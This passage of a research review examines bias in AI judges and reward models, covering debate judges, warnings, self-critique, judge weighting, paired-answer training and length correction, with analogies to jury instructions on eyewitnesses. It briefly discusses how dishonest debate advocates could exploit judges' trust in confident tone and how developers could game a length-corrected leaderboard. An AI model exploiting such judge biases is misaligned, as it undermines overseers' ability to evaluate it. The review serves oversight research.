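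Among people who heard a brief standard instruction, 26% convicted when the identification was strong and 23% when it was weak. Among those who heard the Henderson instructions, the figures were 12% and 9%. Convictions fell by more than half, but the gap between strong and weak identifications stayed at three percentage points.

These jurors hardly distinguished the two identifications even with the standard instruction, so they may not have noticed the differences or known that the differences mattered. The Henderson instructions were also three times as long, at 15 minutes. Papailiou and colleagues suggest that jurors may have taken such a long warning as a sign that the judge distrusted the witness.

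Two other experiments also found that instructions did not help jurors distinguish stronger identifications from weaker ones. In *Henderson Instructions*, 468 mock jurors became more sceptical of the identification in general, but this did not affect their verdicts. In *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom*, 79 juries deliberated, and the instructions changed neither individual jurors' verdicts nor the juries' verdicts. The juries convicted more often when the police had used good procedures, whether or not they heard the instructions.

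### Instructions that improved discrimination

Some instructions have worked better. Jurors tend to rely on how sure a witness sounds in court. *Sensitizing jurors to eyewitness confidence using "reason-based" judicial instructions* (Garrett, Crozier and colleagues, 2023) tested an instruction that briefly explained why they should discount this and rely instead on the witness's confidence at the line-up.

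In a first experiment with 1,614 people, the instructions reduced guilty votes, but people may have simply become distrustful of all witnesses. A second experiment, with 2,911 people, varied how sure the witness had been at the line-up. People who heard the reasons together with a direct instruction ("You should consider ...") were better at telling reliable witnesses from unreliable ones than people who heard other versions.

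In *Keep it simple*, Lockamyeir, Carlson and colleagues (2023) also found that people could learn to discount the confidence eyewitnesses express in court. Extracts from the Henderson instructions helped, and short directives from an expert on eyewitnesses helped more.

These instructions gave jurors a better cue in place of the misleading one. A judge in an AI debate usually has no record of how sure the debater was before it had a reason to persuade anyone. The nearest equivalent may be the probability that a model assigns internally to its answer, which separated right answers from wrong ones well in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

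Teaching can also work. In an experiment that Papailiou and colleagues describe, 293 students read about a murder trial. With standard instructions, about 30% convicted whether the eyewitness evidence was strong or weak. After a 24-slide lesson on what makes an identification reliable, 55% convicted on the strong evidence and 16% on the weak. The lesson helped students tell strong evidence from weak instead of making them distrust all of it.

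*Evaluating witness testimony* offers an explanation for the difference. A juror who hears only that confident witnesses can be wrong cannot tell when one is. The juror may then dismiss every witness, forget the warning, or apply it only to a witness who already seemed unconvincing. The paper recommends giving reasons and examples, and giving them before the evidence, because jurors start fitting the evidence into a story as soon as they hear it.

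However, more information does not always help. In *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, Helm and Chen (2025) had each participant assess four real identifications, two right and two wrong, by people who had watched a video of someone stealing a laptop. Some participants first read a warning that a convincing witness may be wrong. Others read that witnesses are right, on average, about 65% of the time when their confidence is low, 75% when it is moderate and 95% when it is high. Helm and Chen found no evidence that either instruction worked.

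The averages may not have suited this task, because they came from earlier experiments in which most identifications were right, while half of the identifications here were wrong. Anyone who applied the figures literally would have believed all four witnesses. An overseer who tells judges how much to trust a cue would face the same problem if the cue's validity changed, as it would once advocates learned to use it.

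Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, in *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), recommended checklists as one way to make trial judges deliberate instead of relying on intuition. They did not test whether checklists improve verdicts.

### Warning a model judge or asking it to criticise itself

In October 2026, Yin, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of adding a warning to the prompts of three model judges (Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B) in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They used a set of 500 items for each of seven biases. Four of the sets, including one on length, came from earlier research. The other three were new and covered invented citations, assertive wording and formatting.

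The researchers built the new sets from questions that came with a right and a wrong answer. The citation and assertiveness tests used TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions, and the formatting test used grade-school mathematics problems. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, then made the wrong answer more impressive and the right one less so. One question asks what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The right answer is that nothing in particular happens, and the wrong one is that phones die, with a citation to a 2021 paper by Sokolov and others. The researchers randomised which answer came first and checked 50 items of each new kind by hand.

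The judges made their choices under three conditions:

- **Ordinary prompt.** It told the judge to focus on factual correctness and avoid any potential bias.
- **Warning.** It also described the specific bias. The warning about citations said that fake references do not make an answer more correct, and that the judge should not penalise an answer for lacking references or sounding unsure.
- **Self-critique.** The judge chose with the ordinary prompt. It then read a description of the bias and reasoned about whether its choice showed that bias, before choosing again.

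Neither remedy requires training, unlike a fine-tuned bias detector. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer in the four tests that involve style.

| Judge | Cue | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Invented citations | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Assertive wording | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
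| Claude Opus 4.6 | Length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Invented citations | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Assertive wording | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Formatting | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Length | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Invented citations | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Assertive wording | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
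| Gemma 4 26B | Formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

Invented citations misled the judges most, and the warning helped most with them. The warning did almost nothing against formatting and length. Self-critique was more reliable across the seven biases. It improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, while the warning improved 13 and made 7 slightly worse.

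With the ordinary prompt, Claude got 106 of the 500 citation items wrong. The warning corrected 62 of these errors and self-critique corrected 28. Self-critique never changed a right choice to a wrong one, while the warning did so about three times, judging by the accuracy figures.

Self-critique often failed even when Claude recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false. Claude decided that it had chosen the answer for its relevance and so had not been biased. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked whether the choice was biased, not whether it was wrong, and told Claude to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased.

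Some of the 106 errors may not be about citations. One question is what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The supposedly wrong answer is that the paper documented a link between vaccination and autism. The paper was real and did claim this, although the journal later retracted it for fraud. The supposedly right answer is that there is no such link, followed by "not totally sure though". A judge could prefer the first answer because it describes the paper, or because the second one hedges.

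### A test that a reversed bias would pass

A more serious problem with the three new tests is that the cue always accompanied the wrong answer, so a judge could score 100% by ignoring the content and picking whichever answer had no citation. Gemma's score could have risen from 51.0% to 74.8% because the warning made it ignore the citations, or because the warning made it avoid answers that had them.

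The two would have very different effects on a judge in a real debate, where the honest side may also cite sources. Suppose that when the right answer had the citation, Claude was right 97% of the time without the warning and 85% with it. Its accuracy on a balanced test would then be about 88% with or without the warning. Yin and colleagues did not test cases where the right answer had the citation.

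The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested already avoided answers with invented citations, even when those answers were better. If a warning made such a judge avoid these answers even more, its judgments would get worse, but the test used by Yin and colleagues would score the change as an improvement.

Some evidence suggests that the warnings did not simply make judges prefer answers without the cue. The warnings told judges not to penalise such answers, but did not tell judges to favour them. On formatting, a judge that always chose the answer without the cue would have scored perfectly, yet the warning did not raise accuracy. However, accuracy on formatting was already above 90%, so it had little room to improve.

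Yin and colleagues also give no accuracy figures for the unaltered answers, so it is unclear how many errors the cues caused. A judge that mistakes a misconception for fact will choose it with or without a citation. The rewriting also did not always work as described. In their example of assertiveness, the right answer was supposed to sound hesitant but contains no hedging.

Brown and colleagues used both true and false notes to test their instruction not to defer. The instruction mostly made Sonnet accept fewer notes of either kind, much as the Henderson instructions lowered belief in both strong and weak identifications.

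A developer also has to know which bias to warn about. Yin and colleagues tried a version of self-critique that asked Claude only whether "any systematic bias" had influenced it. They describe this as nearly as effective as naming the bias, and for some biases it was. But against citation bias the general question raised accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 5.6 when the bias was named, and against length bias by 0.8 points, compared with 4.6. Giving Claude a list of all seven biases worked better, raising accuracy by 5.6 points for citations and 3.8 for length. A list still covers only the cues that someone has thought of, and an advocate in training may find others.

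Nor does recognising a cue necessarily help a judge decide, as the detective debates showed.

### Prompts that help one judge and not another

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias across five model judges. Some changed the prompt, for instance by asking the judge to reason step by step or to score each answer on five criteria. Others asked the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted. A combined method did all of these.

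The test used 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. MT-Bench is a collection of chatbot answers with people's votes on which is better. LLMBar is more relevant to style, because each pair contains a clearly better answer and a worse one with superficially appealing features.

| Judge | MT-Bench, basic prompt | MT-Bench, step by step | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, basic prompt | LLMBar, step by step | LLMBar, combined |
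|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |

Claude benefited most from step-by-step reasoning, which raised its LLMBar accuracy by 13 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not benefit at all. The combined method helped three of the judges on MT-Bench but lowered Llama's LLMBar accuracy by 13 points. Part of that drop came from the rule about ties, because LLMBar has no ties and every tie a judge declared counted as a mistake. An overseer could send the cases a judge calls ties to a person.

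Of the methods in these tests, scoring each answer on five criteria is the closest to the checklists that Guthrie and colleagues recommended. Used alone, it changed agreement on MT-Bench by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. On LLMBar, it lowered Llama's accuracy by 8 points.

MT-Bench measures a judge's agreement with people's votes, which may also reflect style. The combined method raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points but did not weaken Claude's preference for formatted answers. Soumik measured such preferences separately, using pairs of answers that gave the judge no good reason to prefer either one. In the table, +100 means the judge always preferred the answer with the cue, and −100 means it always preferred the other.

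| Judge | Preference for headings, bullet points and bold type | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +76 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +72 | +24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +68 | −12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +40 | +44 |
| GPT-4o | +10 | −4 |

Claude's score for formatting was +68 with the basic prompt, +73 with the combined method and +49 with step-by-step reasoning, so reasoning weakened the preference but left it strong. People did not seem to share it. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

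The five judges treat length differently, so no single instruction would suit them all. Telling a judge not to favour long answers might correct Llama or Gemini but make Claude penalise long answers too much, although Claude's score comes from only 50 pairs and could be due to chance. The instruction would also have to let judges reward completeness. When Soumik cut a good answer to about 40% of its length, all the judges correctly preferred the full version at least 88% of the time.

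Newer models have replaced most of these judges, so the figures are a poor guide to current judges. But the results suggest that a developer should test an instruction on the judge that will use it, and retest it after changing the judge.

### Telling a judge to check the claims

Another approach is to tell the judge to check each claim, which would reduce the influence of style. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reports an experiment in which judges received this kind of instruction. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

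The researchers measured the judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying correct solutions and a score for identifying wrong ones. A judge that accepts every solution or rejects every solution therefore scores poorly. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 43 out of 100.

They also had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' explanations and decide whether each judge had done its own checking, for instance by tracing the program on an example, or had only repeated what the advocates said. The last two columns show how often judges checked when their verdicts were correct.

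| Advocate and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked in consultancy | Judge checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
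| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the three judges that checked the critic's claims, but not the two that often just summarised them. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was also better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the unaided judge or slightly worse.

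In one transcript, a judge reviewed a program that was supposed to build a tree with certain properties but accepted some inputs for which no such tree exists. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples given in the problem and approved the program. When a critic pointed out a faulty limit in the program, the judge made up a new input, traced the program on it and found the error.

In another transcript, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and approved it with 99% confidence. The program had no such rule, so the judge's explanation only looked like a careful check.

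### Whether the prompts caused the difference

The judges' prompts don't account for why debate helped only one of the three pairs on programming problems. All three judges were told to verify solutions independently, trace the code on at least one example and treat the advocate's defence as potentially biased. In debate, Qwen3.5-35B nearly always checked solutions itself, while gpt-oss-20B usually did not. The judges on the puzzles had different prompts, so comparisons between the puzzles and the programming problems are less clear.

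The prompts affected how much debate seemed to help. Elasky and colleagues removed the clauses about checking and bias from the prompts and had Qwen3.5-35B judge the same programs again. Its macro-F1 hardly changed in debate (83.3 before, 84.7 after) but rose from 69.2 to 77.4 in consultancy. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, so about half of it had come from a prompt that made the judge worse at consultancy.

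The demand for checking seems to have led the judge to invent faults. In one debate, both advocates correctly said that a program worked. The judge rejected the program, claiming that it would overwrite the wrong item in a list, although the preceding line of code prevented that. Telling a judge that an advocate is biased may have the same effect as telling jurors that memory is unreliable. The change of prompt affected a larger Qwen judge much less.

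For gpt-oss-20B, removing the clauses lowered macro-F1 in every format, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in a form the software could not read. Debate still gave the judge no advantage over consultancy. The researchers did not repeat the test with the other three pairs.

It is hard to say how much the judge's checking contributed, because the critic's advantage and the checking went together in all five pairs and no experiment varied one without the other. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 in debate was within three points of the critic's, which could also happen if the judge adopted the critic's opinion. The evidence that it did not comes from Claude Opus's reading of the transcripts, which no person checked.

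Elasky and colleagues suggest asking the judge to compare the two sides' accounts and name the check that would best decide between them, but they have not tested this. In the false-note experiment, the Claude judges often deferred to the supposed expert even after checking properly, so an instruction to check may also need to cover what the judge should do when its own findings contradict an advocate.

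## Tests of training, selecting and correcting judges

If telling a judge to ignore style isn't enough, an overseer could train the judge, choose judges who are less easily swayed, or adjust the verdicts afterwards. The best evidence on training people comes from psychology experiments unrelated to AI, but researchers have tested several methods directly on models.

### Training people with practice and feedback

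In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested whether a single training session could reduce common biases. Some people watched a video, and others played a game that gave them practice and personal feedback. The table shows the smallest reductions in bias for each kind of training.

| Training | Reduction in bias immediately | Reduction at least two months later |
|---|---|---|
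| Game | 31.9% | 23.6% |
| Video | 18.6% | 19.2% |

People also improved on types of problems the training had not covered. The game's advantage seems to have shrunk after two months, but the comparison is rough because the figures are only minimums.

Sellier and colleagues (2019) tested whether one of these games helps outside the laboratory. The game targeted confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Students played it either before or after working on an unannounced business case in one of their courses. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* describes the case, in which a racing team must decide whether to race. The story and payoffs make racing seem attractive, but the data show that the engine will almost certainly fail.

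Among the study's 290 participants, those who had already trained were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, according to the abstract in MindBlog's *Training to reduce cognitive biases* (2019). The timetable determined who trained first, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

This result does not show whether training makes people overcorrect, though PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* takes it as evidence that training does not, because the trained students chose the best option more often. The tempting option in this case was wrong, so a student who had merely learned to distrust tempting options would also have done better. Similarly, a judge could pass the tests of Yin and colleagues by avoiding every answer with a citation. A second case, in which the tempting option was right, would have shown whether the students overcorrected.

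This training did not cover tone, length or citations. Sah and Zhou and their colleagues gave people feedback on confident advisers, with mixed results, but their participants were learning how far to trust one adviser, not which cues to ignore in general.

The debate experiments by Michael, Khan, Rahman, Carro, Liu and their colleagues did not compare trained judges with untrained ones. Such a trial will need practice debates in which each cue appears equally often on the right and wrong sides. If bold type appeared mostly on the wrong side, for example, the judges would learn to distrust bold type.

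UK AISI asks in its agenda whether human judges can also learn how long to spend on each choice, since the best policy is to decide quickly when a choice is either very easy or very hard.

### Choosing judges and weighting their votes

In its agenda, UK AISI also raises the open question of whether developers could align models better by weighting judges' verdicts before pooling them. Developers could give less weight to verdicts that a judge is unsure about, or to judges whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

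A developer could also weight judges by their track record, after giving them questions with known answers. This could help a great deal when judges differ in skill, as they did in the debates of Michael and colleagues. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and four others are right 60% of the time, and they err independently. If all five have an equal vote, the majority is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. The ideal weight for a judge who is right with probability p is:

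ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The best judge gets a weight of 2.20 and each of the other four gets 0.41. The best judge therefore outvotes the other four combined, and the panel is right 90% of the time.

A judge can score well on a short test by luck. If 20 judges who are all right 75% of the time each answer 20 questions, the top scorer will typically get 18 right and appear to be right 90% of the time. The developer would have to test the top scorers again on new questions.

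Choosing judges by track record can also favour those who rely on style. Suppose one judge ignores tone, while another tends to agree with whichever side sounds surer.

| Debates | Judge who ignores tone | Judge swayed by tone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side sounds surer | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong side sounds surer | 70% | 50% |
| Test in which the correct side sounds surer 80% of the time | 70% | 82% |
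| Later debates in which the wrong side sounds surer 80% of the time | 70% | 58% |

The developer would pick the second judge, whose accuracy would fall by 24 points once dishonest advocates learned to sound confident. If a test put the confident tone on each side equally often, both judges would average 70%, but the second would score 90% when the correct side sounded confident and 50% when the wrong side did, showing that tone sways its decisions.

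Weighting verdicts by confidence has a similar problem. In the detective debates, judges who felt surer were somewhat more likely to have chosen the side that used the persuasive device, so giving confident verdicts more weight could have strengthened the device's effect.

### Teaching a reward model with paired answers

A developer can change a model judge's habits by training it on new examples. A reward model prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the same logistic function as in the detective debates. It learns from human choices, which often correlate with style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a popular training set. When only one of two answers used a structured format such as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon.

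To teach a reward model to ignore jargon, a developer can build some pairs that differ only in jargon and others that differ only in correctness. Suppose the model scores three answers to the ship question like this:

| Answer | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| "The water tanks are leaking." | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "The crew is about to mutiny." | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "The crew displays pre-mutinous affective withdrawal." | 1.2 | 0.3 |

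Before training, the model prefers the wrong answer with jargon to the correct one with 57% probability. The two mutiny answers differ only in jargon, so the developer labels them a tie. If d is the difference between their scores, the training penalty for a tie is:

−½ × [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

The penalty is 0.81 when d is 1.0 and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when d is 0, so training brings the two scores together. The plain answers about the tanks and the mutiny differ only in correctness, so their penalty is −ln σ(d), which falls as the correct answer's score rises relative to the other's. Without pairs like these, the model could minimize the penalty on every tie by giving all answers the same score. With the scores in the last column, the model has a 65% probability of preferring the correct answer to the one with jargon.

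### Penalising a cue instead of ignoring it

Bharadwaj and colleagues built simpler pairs by taking one answer that people had chosen and one they had rejected, then having GPT-4o add a cue to the rejected one. They then trained the reward model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each cue. Because the cue is always added to the worse answer, these pairs teach the model to penalize the cue rather than ignore it.

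The researchers tested four reward models on 100 questions for each cue. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the cue, then rewrote that version to remove it. Comparing these two versions, rather than comparing one with the original, made it less likely that side effects of rewriting explained a preference. Three people also judged each pair. The table shows how training changed the reward models, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

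| Cue | Change in how often the models preferred the answer with the cue | Change in how often they disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattering agreement | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

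Training clearly brought the models' judgments closer to people's on jargon and vagueness, although the human judgments on vagueness came from three of the researchers because the questions needed expert knowledge. Before training, the models had not favoured structure or flattery more than people did. Their disagreement with people on these two cues rose slightly after training, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection.

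Training reward models against length, jargon and vagueness together also reduced their preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2% (people's was 33.7%) and their preference for jargon from 47.5% to about 23% (people's was 20.9%). Their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better answer, fell by only about 0.9% on average.

These people mostly preferred the shorter answer, whereas participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues trusted longer explanations more. Seeing both versions side by side may have made the padding easier to notice. A reward model that matches people's judgments also has their biases.

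### Training without a list of cues

Both kinds of pair require the developer to know which cue to remove. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement with a method called Crome, described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). They had a language model list the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and rewrite answers to be better or worse on one of them. They then used the resulting pairs to train the reward model to reward those qualities.

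To teach the reward model what to ignore, the researchers attached pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labelled each pair a tie. For example, the answers about leaking tanks and mutiny are equally useless if the question is how to bake bread. A reward model that still prefers one must be responding to something other than how well it answers the question. The tie label discourages this even if nobody has identified the cue.

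The table compares Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also uses mismatched questions and answers. All the reward models were built on Gemma-2-9B. One version compared two answers directly, and the other scored each answer separately. Chat-Hard is a part of RewardBench that draws heavily on LLMBar's tricky comparisons.

| Training | Direct comparison, all of RewardBench | Direct comparison, Chat-Hard | Separate scores, all of RewardBench | Separate scores, Chat-Hard |
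|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 79.1% | 58.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 85.5% | 65.8% |

Crome improved overall accuracy, mostly on safety and reasoning questions. On Chat-Hard, the part of the test most relevant to style, it beat ordinary training but did worse than RRM in three of six comparisons across different base models.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested the reward models on text altered in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. Crome's accuracy fell by 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%.

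A reward model that resists ordinary cues may still fail when another model's answers are optimised to score well on it. As a mild test, the researchers had Gemma write up to 32 answers to each question and used each reward model to select the best one. With 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's selection 45% of the time and RRM's 22% of the time, and the rest were ties. Crome's lead grew with the number of answers, which is encouraging. But GPT-4 has its own style preferences, and Gemma was not trained on the reward models' choices, as it would be in practice.

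### Correcting the reward for stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models with corrected rewards. They first added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this number, reward models consistently preferred the copy with high confidence, even when the answer was the worse one in its original pair. The bias shrank but persisted when the prompt did not ask for a confidence rating.

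The researchers tried two corrections. One retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that people had chosen and low confidence on answers that people had rejected. The other kept the old reward model and changed the reward during training:

reward = r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence line, a is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 20%. An answer that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 20%. The model therefore earns the most by stating high confidence only when its answer scores above the average.

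Both methods are meant to make confidence informative rather than to make the judge ignore it. But neither uses an answer key, so both depend on the reward model to identify good answers.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

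| Training | CommonsenseQA, calibration error | CommonsenseQA, accuracy | TruthfulQA, calibration error | TruthfulQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 20.8 | 71.8% | 46.1 | 41.1% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 17.3 | 76.4% | 42.5 | 46.5% |
| Ordinary reward, some prompts ask for confidence | 22.2 | 77.5% | 54.8 | 44.1% |
| Retrained reward model | 12.1 | 77.1% | 39.9 | 47.0% |
| Adjusted reward | 4.6 | 77.0% | 34.9 | 44.6% |

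Leng and colleagues report that ordinary RLHF makes calibration worse, but here it improved calibration slightly. Calibration got much worse when the model had to state its confidence during training and the biased reward model scored the result. Both corrections reversed the decline and had little effect on accuracy.

Retraining the reward model and adjusting the reward did less to help stated confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 0.58 after ordinary RLHF, 0.56 with the retrained reward model and 0.58 with the adjusted reward. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 0.54, 0.58 and 0.49, respectively. The models had mainly learned to sound less sure, so their confidence would still have done little to help a judge decide which answers to believe.

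### A second model that checks for bias

Many overseers use a commercial model as the judge and can't retrain it. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, left the judge unchanged and trained a separate model, the detector, to review its verdicts. The detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict, then writes out its reasoning and decides whether the verdict was biased. If it decides it was, the judge reads the reasoning and chooses again.

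To train the detector, the researchers built an ordinary and an altered version of each question. The alterations involved length, answer order, claims about what most people prefer, and emotional tone. A verdict counted as biased if the judge was right on the ordinary version and wrong on the altered one. A reasoning model then decided whether each verdict was biased and explained why, and the researchers kept the explanations that reached the correct conclusion. They trained detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 1,670 of these explanations.

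With the 8-billion-parameter detector, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 91.2% on the length test and from 82.4% to 85.2% on the emotional tone test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 96.4% on length and from 81.4% to 87.2% on emotional tone. Newer models have since replaced both judges.

The length test has a serious weakness. In its mathematics problems, the right answer was a bare number and the wrong one was a full written solution, so a detector could do very well by objecting whenever the judge chose the longer answer. A detector trained on the yes-or-no labels without the explanations did learn to treat shorter answers as better.

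The explanations may not have solved this entirely. With the detector's help, Llama-3.1-8B was right on 92% of the altered problems, but it was right on both versions of a problem only 44% of the time. It was therefore right on at most 52% of the ordinary versions, where both answers included working. Either the detector solved the problems for the judge or it steered the judge towards the shorter answer.

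Some of the benefit carried over to factual questions, where a detector trained on mathematics raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 71.2% to 79.6%. But this was still a test of length bias, and Yin and colleagues found that the detector transferred poorly to new biases.

### Removing the effect of length afterwards

An overseer can also correct the results statistically without changing the judge's verdicts. AlpacaEval compares chatbots by having GPT-4 Turbo choose between each chatbot's answers to 805 requests and a baseline model's. AlpacaEval did not originally control for length, partly because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers. Once it became a public leaderboard, however, chatbot developers could raise their models' scores by making the answers longer.

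Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted the verdicts with a model of this form:

log-odds of winning = quality + b × tanh(difference in length ÷ its standard deviation) + difficulty

Quality is how good the chatbot is compared with the baseline, b is the effect of length, and difficulty accounts for how hard each request is. The tanh function makes each further increase in length matter less. To estimate how often the chatbot would win if the answers were equally long, the researchers set the length term to zero and kept the other terms.

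The correction made scores depend much less on length. GPT-4 Turbo, competing against its own usual answers, won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The rankings' correlation with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

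A developer could try to exploit the length correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the formula attributes the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then limited how much the formula could attribute to length, which reduced the win rate to 12.2%.

The same approach works for other cues if the researcher adds a term for each. In 2024, LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, published an analysis that separated style from substance in the site's votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite this analysis as evidence of an excessive preference for long answers and lists.

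These methods correct averages but don't identify which individual verdicts were wrong, so they are more useful to a developer ranking models than to a reviewer deciding whether to approve one piece of code. Dubois and colleagues suggest also using their method in RLHF. A developer who did so would probably have to keep estimating the effect of length, because it could change as the model learned.

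A more basic problem is that the formula also removes wins that longer answers earn by being better. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. On 50 of them, its answers are as long as the baseline's, and it wins 25. On the other 50, its answers are longer and better, and it wins 40. Its overall win rate is 65%, but the formula attributes the extra wins to length, so the corrected win rate is 50%.

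The right figure is 50% if the extra text was padding, but 65% if the longer answers caught mistakes that the baseline had missed. The lengths and verdicts are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine which figure is right.

An experiment could separate the effect of padding from that of extra content. Suppose a researcher adds padding to one of two equally good answers and finds that the judge chooses the padded one 55% of the time. Removing only this effect lowers the chatbot's win rate on the longer answers from 80% to about 77%, and its overall win rate from 65% to 63%. The chatbot keeps most of the credit for its extra content, provided that the judge reacts to padding in real answers as it did in the experiment.
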